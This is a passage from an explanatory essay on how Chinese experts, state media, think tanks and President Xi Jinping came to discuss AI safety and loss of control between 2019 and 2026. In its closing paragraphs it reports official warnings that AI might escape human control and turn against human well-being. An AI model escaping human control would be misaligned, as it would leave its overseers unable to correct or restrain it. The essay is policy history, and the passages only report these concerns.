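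Chinese experts began to speak openly about AI causing human extinction before senior officials did. Zeng Yi, a member of the 2019 committee, told the UN Security Council that this risk existed in both the short and the long term. Zeng also signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American non-profit that works on the danger of superintelligence, was collecting encouraging statements, so its selection doesn't show how common such views were. But Zeng was not an outsider, as RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* still lists Zeng as a member of the governance committee and founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

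The press had picked up the subject by 2023. In *驯服AI,用技术对抗技术风险* ("Taming AI: using technology against technological risk"), 陈 and 伊 asked in the Global Times whether humanity should pause AI development, though they began with Bill Gates's view that the risks were real but controllable.

By 2025 institutions had taken up the concern. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) a pivotal moment for the country's governance of the most advanced AI, but they also saw substantial domestic challenges ahead of it. As their title suggests, leading experts built the association. Its name puts development next to safety, much as the committee had done in 2019.

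In April 2025 the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state think tank, sorted the ethical risks of AI into five kinds: violations of individual rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control. The first four roughly match duties in the 2019 principles, while loss of control could only come under the committee's closing sentence about more advanced AI.

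The older terms remained in use alongside the new ones. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another state institute, subtitled its report on AI safety governance "develop responsible AI", the same subtitle the committee had used. The academy wanted a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development, meaning that safety supports growth.

By then, human control had become a theme of its own. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) is an interview with the engineer Wu Hequan about the risks of AI agents. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses to ensure this. His position was stricter than that of the committee in 2019, which had listed controllability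 among the properties that developers should gradually improve.

Xi still used the formula "safe, reliable and controllable", and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In its commentary on the speech, Xinhua added that without reins the horse might turn wild and escape human control. Xinhua also assured readers that the aim was not to shackle AI's development. *Anquan* still meant both "safety" and "security". In the same speech, Xi objected to countries that stretched the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others.

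Xi also said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) must be improved. Xinhua wrote of preventing AI from running out of control and turning against human well-being, but the specific dangers it named were more familiar, such as biased algorithms and misuse of data. In 2019 Li Meng had warned against fearing strong AI too soon, but by July 2026 Xi and Xinhua were both calling for precautions against losing control of AI.
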